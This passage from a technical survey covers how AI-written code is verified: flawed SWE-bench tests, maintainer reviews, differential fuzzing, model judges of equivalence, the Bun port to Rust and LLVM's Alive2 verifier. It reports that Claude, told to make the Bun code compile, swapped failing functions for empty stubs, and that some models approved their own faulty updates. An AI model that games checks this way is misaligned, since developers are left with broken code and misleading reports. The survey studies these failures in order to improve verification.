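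Fixing the benchmark's log parser changed the recorded tests for more than half the tasks in each subset. It also exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, without any new tests.

Other wrong patches passed because nobody had written a test that would expose them. To find these, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on the developers' fixes and the agents' patches, and reviewed differing results by hand. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in Verified, despite its human screening. In one, a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, another plotting library, was supposed to handle missing values in its inputs x and y. The original test had values missing from both. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed. It passed the original test but failed when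 only x had a missing value.

On the tasks with insufficient tests, 170 of 599 accepted patches in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%) were wrong. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark because they exclude every task where the researchers found no weakness. Correcting both kinds of fault changed 18 of 44 places on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified one. At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon's agent had led devlo by 55% to 54.2%, but they tied at 53.6% after the corrections.

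### What maintainers would merge

A project may reject a patch that works. In a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 agent patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and decided whether they would merge each one. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

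The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Because this showed that the maintainers' decisions are noisy, METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks therefore scores 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the SWE-bench scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

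Some rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked, but the maintainers objected to the code's quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. A better test suite wouldn't catch these problems, because functionally equivalent patches can differ in quality. The 24-point gap includes rejections for code quality, so it overstates how often SWE-bench accepts patches that don't work. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

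The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers were lenient, however, in ignoring their usual requirement that a patch include tests.

### Correct patches that the tests reject

Tests can also reject correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

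In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not share. For example, one fix to Pylint, a Python code checker, added a function called get_annotation. The tests import it by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue, so an otherwise correct patch fails if it doesn't define a function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description did not request. One SymPy fix resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one.

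OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed by this standard. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

METR found far fewer false rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a rejected patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether this had happened, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

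A model can sometimes pass an unfair test because it has memorized the answer. One Django task requires a parameter named edit_only, which the issue doesn't ask for. In its reasoning on this task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI also found that each model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

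SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that it covers Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Many had tests that were too strict. The engineers also found tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%. The other 445 tasks were not reviewed as closely, so they may contain further faults.

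Adding tests can reduce false acceptances but cause more false rejections. In the SWE-ABS project, described by Wu and colleagues, researchers strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. They found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the developers' fix, and they revised or removed those tests. The resulting test suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, since the new tests could contain other mistakes.

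### Tests that agents write themselves

When an agent works on an open issue, there is no developers' fix and often no test for the fault. Many agents therefore write their own tests, which brings back the risk of overfitting. Wu and colleagues report an experiment on 449 tasks in which language models revised patches using machine-written tests. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After revision, 251 passed, but 64 of them failed the hidden tests. Revision added a net 8 patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the machine-written ones. For GPT-4o, the corresponding increases were 9 and 13.

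Models released in 2026 still write unreliable tests. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues and ran those tests on 82,579 agent-generated patches. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests.

| Model writing the tests | Issues reproduced | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
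| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

"Issues reproduced" means that the tests failed on the old code and passed with the developers' fix. The last column is very strict because the tests must also correctly classify every patch for an issue, about 133 of them. The acceptance and rejection rates are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reject about half of the correct patches and accept 11.4% of the wrong ones. If half of all candidates were correct, about 19% of the accepted patches would be wrong.

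Some of these errors are really different interpretations of what the issue requires. In one task, the Caddy web server fails to start when a setting lists several network addresses. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignores the order of the addresses and requires an error when the setting is empty. The issue specifies neither the order nor the error. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests seemed weak or too specific, but their labels still depend on the remaining tests being correct.

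### What a test result should record

A pass rate alone doesn't show which of these problems affected it. Wu and colleagues audited 33 studies and benchmarks, then proposed recording five kinds of evidence for each judgement about a patch. The right-hand column applies their list to a SWE-bench Verified score.

| Dimension | What to record | For a SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and what the agent saw of them | Developers wrote them; hidden during the task, but public and possibly in the training data |
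| Behavioural scope | Which behaviours and inputs the tests cover | The issue, and whatever else is in the test files that the developers changed |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from | Assertions written to accompany the developers' fix |
| Execution integrity | Which tests ran, in what environment, and how errors were handled | Depends on the software version and on how it reads the logs |
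| Label adjudication | Who settled doubtful cases, and how many remain uncertain | Nobody reviews individual patches; the tests decide |

Wu and colleagues count a test as independent evidence only if both its content and its results stay hidden until the agent has settled on a patch, because pass-or-fail results alone can guide the next attempt. They also want reports to give the number of candidate patches tried, the rule for stopping and the number of patches used to calculate each percentage. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports lead to better decisions about patches.

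Reports should also state whether a check needed the developers' fix. PatchDiff and UTBoost compare patches with that fix, so they can audit a benchmark but can't check a patch for an unsolved issue. For open issues, Wu and colleagues suggest explicit contracts, tests derived from the requirements, invariants that the patch must preserve, or review by a maintainer.

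## Refactorings and ports compared by fuzzing and by model judgement

A refactoring or a port should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so a verifier can use the old program as its test oracle. Nobody has to write down the expected results, and the check doesn't need a fix by the project's developers to compare against, as PatchDiff does. The verifier only needs inputs to run both versions on. If it can't run them, it can use a language model to judge from the code whether they behave the same.

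### How differential fuzzing works

Differential fuzzing is differential testing on machine-generated inputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used it to check changes to short Python programs, in five steps:

1. Infer the permitted inputs. GPT-4 proposed constraints on the type of each argument and on how the arguments relate to one another, and people checked them by hand.
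2. Generate inputs that meet the constraints. A fuzzer called Atheris produced 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each complete program.
3. Run both versions on each input.
4. Compare the outputs.
5. Reject the change at the first mismatch, and accept it if every output matches.

Mistakes in the first step can make the fuzzer reject a correct change or miss an incorrect one. Suppose a refactoring replaces a linear search with a binary search, which works only on sorted lists. The change is correct if the program only ever receives sorted lists, but a fuzzer that generates unsorted ones will reject it. If the input constraints are too narrow, the fuzzer may never reach the inputs on which the two versions differ.

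The fourth step depends on which results count as observable. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists the return value, any exception, effects outside the program (such as writing a file), changes to objects the caller can still reach, and whether the program terminates. For example, one function might sort a list in place and return it, while another returns a sorted copy. Their return values are equal, but only the first function changes the caller's list.

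Even return values can be compared in more than one way. In Python 2, 4/2 gives the integer 2, but in Python 3 it gives the floating-point number 2.0. Python's == operator treats the two as equal, but using 2.0 as a list index causes an error. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had language models update Python 2 code whose behaviour is easy to change by accident. Under a strict comparison of types and values, 39.7% of the updates changed the behaviour, compared with about 26.7% under ==. Numerical code often needs a looser comparison, because harmless rounding differences would otherwise count as faults.

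A program that uses the current time, a random number or an unordered collection may give different outputs on two identical runs, so a mismatch between versions is weak evidence that their behaviour differs. A tester can run the old version twice and ignore any output that varies, but will then miss real faults in that output. State outside the program causes a similar problem. If both versions write to the same database, the second to run starts with the records that the first left behind. The tester has to restore files, databases and clocks before each run, or replace them with simulated ones. Kachroo and colleagues recommend fixing the permitted inputs, the observable results, the assumptions about outside state and the rule for timeouts before the comparison starts, so that nobody can redefine them after seeing a mismatch.

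### How often refactoring by language models changes behaviour

Dristi and Dwyer asked six language models to simplify or speed up 364 programs from three sets of programming exercises, and to return the original program if they could not change it safely. This produced 4,368 refactorings. The researchers discarded 830 that timed out or failed to compile and fuzzed the other 3,538. Of these, 933 (26%) gave a different output from the original on at least one input. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's Codestral. Simplification, which usually needs smaller edits, went wrong about as often as optimisation.

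The exercises came with their own tests, which failed to detect about a fifth of the faulty refactorings.

| Exercises | Tests per program | Refactorings fuzzed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent, but passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (21%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (22%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22%) |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (22%) |

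If every refactoring that survived fuzzing also passed the tests, then 2,807 refactorings passed the tests and 7% of those were wrong. APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed the same share of faults. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of its tests exercise the same paths through the code. The APPS programs are also more complex, which may make their faults harder to find.

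The other 2,605 refactorings are not proven equivalent. By the 3/k bound, 2,000 matches on independent random inputs would still allow a fault rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, a function called a million times a day could go wrong up to about 1,500 times a day. Some of the discarded refactorings that timed out may also have changed behaviour by introducing endless loops.

Five of the six models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates probably overstate how often the best models of 2026 break a short function. But real programs are harder, and the failure rate had risen from 22% on HumanEval to 32% on APPS. Reddy and colleagues provide the closest figures for newer models. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025 and some older ones. On the Python 2 snippets, which were chosen to cause trouble, 15% to 65% of updates changed behaviour, depending on the model.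 On code that needed no updating, the average was 7%.

### Judging equivalence without running the code

Fuzzing requires working copies of both versions. For a large project, that means installing every dependency, and an old system may need software that is no longer available. Training a coding model can involve checking a great many patches, and running them all takes a lot of computation. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested whether having a language model read the code could replace running it.

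Ugare and Chandra, who work at Meta, ask a model whether two patches would pass and fail exactly the same tests in the project's test suite, which is a narrower question than whether they are fully equivalent. Even a model that always answered correctly would accept a fault that the tests miss. The model can search and read the project's files and run short scripts to check how Python itself behaves, but it can't run the project's code.

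Semi-formal reasoning gives the model a template to fill in. The model first lists, as premises, what each patch changes and what the tests check. For each test, it then traces the code path under both patches and records whether the test passes under each. If a test's outcome differs between the patches, the model gives that test as a counterexample. Otherwise it concludes that the patches are equivalent.

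A pair of patches for Django shows why the tracing matters. Both are meant to print the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000. The first calls format(year, "04d") and keeps the last two characters, and the second computes the remainder after division by 100. For the year 476, both appear to give "76", and a model without the template judged them equivalent. With the template, the model looked up format and found that the file defines its own function of that name. That function expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes.

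Ugare and Chandra used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare the two approaches on 170 pairs of patches selected to be difficult. The counts in this table were calculated from their published percentages.

| | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Non-equivalent pairs wrongly accepted | 15 of 70 | 12 of 70 |
| Equivalent pairs wrongly rejected | 22 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
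| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer false rejections. The judge still accepted 17% of the non-equivalent pairs, compared with 21% without the template.

In a second experiment, the model compared 200 patches written by a coding agent with the developers' fixes. Accuracy was 93% with the template and 87% without it. A single call to the model, with no access to the rest of the project, reached 86%. The set was built so that half the patches were wrong, so the 93% doesn't show how reliable a verdict would be where wrong patches are more or less common.

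The difference can be large. Suppose a judge accepts 17% of wrong changes and 93% of correct ones, as on the difficult pairs:

| Changes that are wrong | Accepted changes that are wrong | Rejected changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 2% | 43% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 89% |

In the last row, 10 of the 1,000 changes are wrong. The judge rejects about 8 of them along with 69 correct changes, so someone has to examine 77 rejections to find 8 faults. Its overall accuracy is 93%, lower than the 99% a verifier would get by accepting everything. The judge is still useful because it reduces the number of wrong changes accepted from 10 to about 2. But since most of its rejections are false alarms, it works better for deciding which changes to test further than for making the final decision. Ordinary agent patches may be easier to judge than these pairs, in which case the real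 rates would be somewhat better.

Even with the template, the model sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed what an outside library function did from its name. In other cases it found a real difference but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. The template requires a trace, but nothing checks that the trace is right. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) proposes a check that converts the model's claims into formal statements and compares them with facts extracted from the program. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) has the model make the claims but uses fixed rules to decide when there is enough evidence for a verdict.

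Models that judge without such a procedure can fail on very short programs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduces CETBench, a benchmark built from solutions to programming-contest problems. It uses seven kinds of small edit, each in a form that preserves behaviour and a form that breaks it. For example, reversing an if-condition preserves behaviour only if its two branches are also swapped. The models almost always recognised identical copies of a program as equivalent, which a plain text comparison could also do, but their accuracy fell sharply after up to five of these edits. Oza and colleagues conclude that the models probably rely more on statistical patterns in the code than on what it does. The main results cover GPT-4o and three small models of about 7 billion parameters, all without tools, so they apply more to quick judgements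 than to agents that trace code through a project.

### Self-review and the option to abstain

Reddy and colleagues tested how well models check their own work. They had 11 models update 60 short Python 2 functions, with three versions of the instructions, for 1,980 updates. In 20 of the functions, a natural-looking update silently changes the results, and the models made this mistake 262 times. Each model then judged whether its own update behaved the same as the old function, without being told who had written the update. In 83 of the 262 cases (32%), the model approved its own faulty update.

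Models varied widely around this average. Six caught all of their own faults, while the other five missed between 21% and 100% of theirs. Three models gave 70 of the 83 wrong approvals. How often a model made mistakes did not predict how well it caught them, since the model with the most faults caught all of them. These figures cover only faulty updates, so they don't show that the six were good judges, because a model that rejected every update would also have caught every fault.

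Most of the wrong approvals involved division. 5/2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. One model explained this difference correctly but still approved its update: "Since the candidate code uses the same division operator, the behavior remains the same". Running both versions on 5 and 2 would have exposed the fault, but the models had no tools for running them. Reddy and colleagues did not test reviews by several models together.

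One way to reduce such errors is to keep the judge from seeing both versions at once. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a system that works out what repair a bug report requires before it reads the proposed patch, so the patch can't influence the reasoning.

Kachroo and colleagues apply a similar idea to equivalence. Their system, FEAGENT, imitates differential fuzzing without running either program. One component maps how the parts of each program depend on one another, and a language model uses this map to propose inputs that might reveal a difference. The model is then called separately for each version to predict what it will do on those inputs. An ordinary program compares the predictions and applies fixed rules. It returns "equivalent" only if the inputs and the evidence cover every point the system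 had to check, "inequivalent" if it finds a stable difference on a permitted input, and "unclear" if the evidence conflicts or is incomplete.

Kachroo and colleagues tested FEAGENT with Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,200 pairs of Python programs from EquiBench, a benchmark for equivalence checking. FEAGENT's answer differed from the published label on 230 pairs. The researchers ran those programs and found that the label was wrong for 216 pairs, or 18% of the total. In one pair, the first program checks only how many times each number appears in a list, while the second checks the numbers themselves. On the list 0, 0, 2, 2, the first returns 4 and the second returns 0.

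They also ran it on 331 agent patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It flagged 109 as different from the developers' fix, and execution confirmed 94 of these (28% of the 331). PatchDiff found a similar share, 30%, by running generated tests on an earlier set of patches. In both cases, a patch that differs from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong.

These results show that FEAGENT is usually right when it disagrees with a label or a test suite. Kachroo and colleagues ran the programs only where there was a disagreement, so the results don't show how often FEAGENT misses a difference. They consider this rate of false acceptances the most important measure.

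### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, language models ported a much larger program, Bun, from Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and many of its bugs came from using memory after releasing it or from never releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate the code in 11 days. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun, works for Anthropic, which owns it, and used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

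The port added more than a million lines, too many for one person to review. Sumner's decision to accept it rested on four kinds of evidence:

- **Tests.** Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so it could check either version without modification. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which evaluate about 1.39 million assertions. Sumner merged the port after every test passed on six platforms, and he checked that none were being skipped.
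- **The Rust compiler.** It reported about 16,000 errors in the first draft, which Claude then fixed. About 4% of the current code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees about memory.
- **Model reviewers.** At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They had none of the author's reasoning and were told to look for reasons why the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that the code released a block of memory while another library was still using it.
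- **Reading by a person.** Sumner compared much of the Zig and Rust code side by side, but not all of it.

When Sumner asked Claude to make all the code compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with empty stubs until he changed the instructions. He gives several examples of bugs that the reviewers caught but does not estimate how many they missed.

By 8 July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the port. Sumner explains four of them:

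- The Zig code performed an update inside an assertion. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the update disappeared as well. This broke the automatic reloading of some web pages during development, but only in release builds.
- When converting certain text, the old code ignored a leftover byte at the end. The Rust function that replaced it crashed.
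- A placeholder value of 64, where the Zig code had used 2,048, reduced the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.
- The code that adds colour to printed messages began to process the text inside them too, so the package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

Sumner attributes most of the 19 to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The Python division errors had the same cause, and this similarity makes such errors hard to find by reading the two versions side by side. Differential fuzzing would probably have found the text-conversion fault quickly, since about half of all random inputs have an odd number of bytes. It would almost certainly have missed the file-name limit, which appears only after hundreds of thousands of names. Sumner does not describe comparing the Zig and Rust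 versions on generated inputs. After the merge, his team began fuzzing Bun's parsers continuously, and 100 billion runs have led to about 15 proposed fixes.

The port also fixed old problems. Prisma, a company that runs Bun in its own products, ran the same script on both versions. The Zig version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed below about 118 MiB through 4,096 rounds. Anthropic had been using the port before its public release. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the version number for Bun 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code when the latest public version was still 1.3.14.

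More regressions appeared after the first public release, version 1.4.0. Bun (2026) lists at least 14 fixes for them in the notes for version 1.4.1, dated 4 September. Some network requests with a short time limit timed out too early, and others could lose the end of a response. A function for deleting directories raised an error instead of deleting them.

The notes don't identify which of these faults came from the port. At least one probably didn't, because it affected a basic array operation in Bun's JavaScript engine, which is written in C++. Version 1.4 combined the port with many new features and more than 2,900 fixes, so a difference from the Zig version could be a porting mistake, a fault in a new feature or an intended improvement. If the team had released the port by itself first, the Zig version would have remained a usable oracle, and most differences would have pointed to porting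 mistakes.

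## Compiler rewrites checked by the Alive2 verifier

Nobody could check Bun's port on every possible input. An optimising compiler makes much smaller changes, often to a few instructions at a time, and an SMT solver can often compare the old and new code on every input at once. Lopes and colleagues built Alive2 to make this comparison for LLVM.

Alive2 uses translation validation, which avoids the need to prove the compiler correct. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++, far too many for a practical proof. *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases* mentions one alternative, which is to write a new compiler designed to be proved correct, such as CompCert. Translation validation leaves the existing compiler unchanged and checks its output. If LLVM turns function A into function B, the validator only has to show that B is an acceptable replacement for A. Each function that LLVM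 rewrites has to be checked separately.

Alive2 compares functions in LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), the language into which LLVM translates source code before optimising it. C and Rust both compile to IR, so the same kind of comparison can also apply to code ported from one to the other. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) takes this approach.

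### From two functions to a formula

Alive2 checks a rewrite in five steps:

1. Take a function as it was before an optimisation and as it is afterwards.
2. Replace each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body.
3. Translate both versions into formulas that give the returned value, the contents of memory and any undefined behaviour in terms of the inputs.
4. Have an SMT solver, Z3, search for an input on which the new version does something the old version did not allow.
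5. Read the answer. If the solver finds such an input, it is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!" The solver may also run out of time or memory.

Suppose a developer wants to replace signed division by 2 with an arithmetic right shift, which is cheaper. The shift moves every binary digit one place to the right and fills the gap with a copy of the sign digit. The solver has to find an x for which

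x / 2 ≠ x >> 1

and x = −1 is one. Division in IR rounds towards zero, so −1 / 2 is 0. In 8 bits, −1 is 11111111, and shifting it gives 11111111 again, so the new code returns −1. The shift rounds down, so the two versions disagree on every negative odd number, which is a quarter of all inputs.

Adding 1 to negative numbers before the shift fixes the rewrite. −1 becomes 0, which the shift leaves at 0, and −3 becomes −2, which the shift turns into −1. Both results match division. A proof that the repaired version is correct for a 32-bit x covers about 4.3 billion values.

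### When x + 1 > x is always true

Replacing "x + 1 > x" with "true" is unsafe if the language defines addition to wrap round when the result doesn't fit in the fixed number of bits used to store it. The largest signed 8-bit number is 127, and adding 1 to it gives −128. Since −128 is not greater than 127, x = 127 is a counterexample.

In C, signed overflow is undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. The compiler records this assumption in IR by marking a signed addition with the flag nsw ("no signed wrap"). If a marked addition overflows, its result is poison, a special value that represents an invalid result and spreads to anything the program calculates from it.

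Alive2 therefore represents each value by two formulas, one for the value itself and one for whether it is poison:

| | Value | Poison? |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | (x + 1) > x, with wraparound | Only if x = 127 |
| New code | true | Never |

The solver first looks for an x that makes the new result poison but not the old one. It then looks for an x where the old result is not poison and the two values differ. Neither exists, so the rewrite is valid. The values differ only at 127, where the old result is poison.

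A check for equivalence would reject this rewrite because poison and "true" are different results. Compilers make such changes constantly, so Alive2 checks refinement. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, set out the rules:

| What the old function does on an input | What the new function may do |
|---|---|
| Triggers immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero | Anything |
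| Returns poison | Return poison or any value, without immediate undefined behaviour |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return the same value, without immediate undefined behaviour |

The reverse rewrite, from "true" to the marked addition, would be wrong because the new code could return poison where the old code returned an ordinary value.

Poison is weaker than immediate undefined behaviour so that compilers can move calculations. Suppose a loop calculates x + 1 on every pass. Doing the addition once, before the loop, is faster, but if the loop runs zero times, the program now performs an addition it used to skip. If overflow were immediately undefined behaviour, moving the addition could break a correct program. With poison, an unused result does no harm. The behaviour becomes undefined only if the program uses the poison in certain ways, such as to decide which branch to take.

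LLVM also has undef values, mostly for memory that the program has not initialised. An undef value can be any number, and it can differ each time the program reads it. A compiler therefore cannot safely replace 2x with x + x when x may be undef, because the two reads of x could give 3 and 4, which add up to 7, while 2x is always even. LLVM's developers have since deprecated undef.

### Bugs that LLVM's tests missed

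Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests, about 36,000 of which test rewrites of IR. Alive2 reported 121 refinement failures. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that fail by design whenever an outside tool runs. Another 43 came from optimisations that were incorrect when a value was undef. The team reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared in 2021, some with the team's patches.

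LLVM had been passing these tests because many of them check very little. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of a test for turning division into a shift, which might check only that the new code contains a shift instruction. This test would accept the faulty rewrite that returns −1 for −1 / 2.

Some of the bugs are hard to see by reading the code. One optimisation changed the sum a + b + c + d into (a + c) + (b + d), so that the processor could do two additions at once, but it kept the nsw flags, which make signed overflow give poison. With 8-bit numbers and a = 100, b = −100, c = 100, d = −100, the original sum stays in range at every step, but the new version computes 100 + 100, which overflows. The developers fixed the bug by removing the flags from the new code, so that the intermediate results wrap round and the final sum is still correct.

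### What "verified" means under a bound

Alive2 copies each loop's body a limited number of times and ignores any execution that needs more iterations. "Verified" therefore means that, under Alive2's model of IR, the new function does only what the old one allowed on every input for which both versions finish within that limit. For a function without loops, the result covers every input.

Raising the bound makes the check stronger but slower. When an optimisation may combine 32 passes of the old loop into one pass of the new loop, Lopes and colleagues recommend at least 64 copies of the old loop's body. This covers two passes of the new loop. In their experiments, a higher bound led to fewer proofs because more checks ran out of time or memory.

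Alive2 also leaves many rewrites undecided. The team compiled five programs, including the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite, and compared functions before and after optimisation. This table adds up the results for the five programs, which include about 24,400 pairs of functions that optimisation had changed:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Counterexample found | 84 | 0.3% |
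| Timed out after a minute | 5,472 | 22% |
| Ran out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Used a feature Alive2 did not support | 12,840 | 53% |

Most of the 84 counterexamples came from a single faulty optimisation. Allowing Alive2 five minutes instead of one increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. Alive2 has improved since 2021, so these shares probably understate what it can do now. But if LLVM had rejected every rewrite that Alive2 did not prove correct, it would have lost most of its optimisations on these programs.

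To measure false acceptances, the team picked 36 known LLVM bugs at random. Alive2 detected 29 and missed seven. One of the seven involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support, and another appeared only after about 65,000 passes through a loop. Alive2 missed the other five because its simplified memory model assumes that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, even if the called function can reach their addresses. Alive2 also examines one function at a time, so it can't check an optimisation that moves code from one function into another.

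Every proof also depends on what IR instructions mean, and LLVM's reference manual defines them in English. The manual did not make clear what the select instruction, which chooses between two values, should do if one of them was poison. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible readings, and a rewrite can be valid under one and invalid under another. They found that different parts of LLVM used several of these readings, which caused LLVM to compile real programs wrongly. The team contributed to eight corrections to the manual, but some questions remained open, so Alive2 had to adopt one of the possible answers.

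The trusted base also includes about 23,000 lines of Alive2's own code, the part of LLVM that reads IR, and Z3. While building Alive2, the team found six soundness bugs in Z3, which could make it give a wrong answer.

### Agents that add optimisations to LLVM

Developers who propose a new optimisation for LLVM often use Alive2 to show that it is correct. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, tested whether agents could implement such optimisations. Their benchmark, PeepholeBench, has 19 tasks based on optimisations that LLVM's developers added from September 2025 onwards. All are peephole optimisations, which replace a short sequence of instructions with a better one. The agent gets the original issue, LLVM's guidelines and, where available, an example of the code before and after. It must then write a general rule and add it to the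 compiler.

In one task, a program shifts the number 4 right by x places and keeps only the last binary digit. Since 4 is 100 in binary, that digit is 1 exactly when x = 2, so the compiler can replace both instructions with the comparison x = 2. The developers' patch covers every power of two and numbers such as 15, whose binary digits are all ones. With 15, the last digit is 1 exactly when x is less than 4. A patch by OpenAI's Codex agent covers only the powers of two.

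LLVM's tests for the 19 tasks contain 270 small programs. The researchers altered these automatically to produce 18,673 more, for example by changing a constant or removing a flag. They compiled the programs with each patched compiler and used Alive2 to check the results for refinement. Another LLVM tool, llvm-mca, estimated the number of processor cycles and micro-operations (the small steps into which a processor breaks each instruction). A rewrite counted as valid if Alive2 verified it and llvm-mca did not estimate it to be slower than the original code. Each model attempted each task three times, and the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

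| Model | Passed LLVM's tests | Valid on all the altered programs | Also no worse than the developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 63% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 54% | 19% |

The validity column overstates how well the patches work, because a compiler that leaves a program unchanged also passes. Leaving programs unchanged was the most common shortcoming, since many rules, like the Codex patch, were correct but too narrow. Each model wrote such a rule for 9 to 13 of the 19 tasks. On average, Sonnet's patches improved 9.0% of the programs, compared with 16.4% for the developers' patches. Gemini's patches improved 16.5%, about the same as the developers', but were valid less often. Newer models have since replaced all four, so current agents may do better.

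Other rules were correct but made the code slower. If a program also uses the shifted number elsewhere, the compiler has to keep the shift, so the rewrite only replaces a fast operation with a slower comparison. The developers' patch for this task makes that mistake. Across all the tasks, the researchers found 288 invalid results from the developers' patches. In 287 of them the new code was slower, and in none was it incorrect.

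Gemini made incorrect rewrites in four tasks, GPT-5.4 in five and GPT-5.4 mini in seven, while Sonnet made none. Some of these rewrites added a flag without justification or failed to check for one. A few patches made the compiler run forever. In one case, an agent's rule changed (y + a) + 8148 into y + (a + 8148), and an existing rule changed it back. Both rewrites can be correct, so checking each one separately would not reveal the loop.

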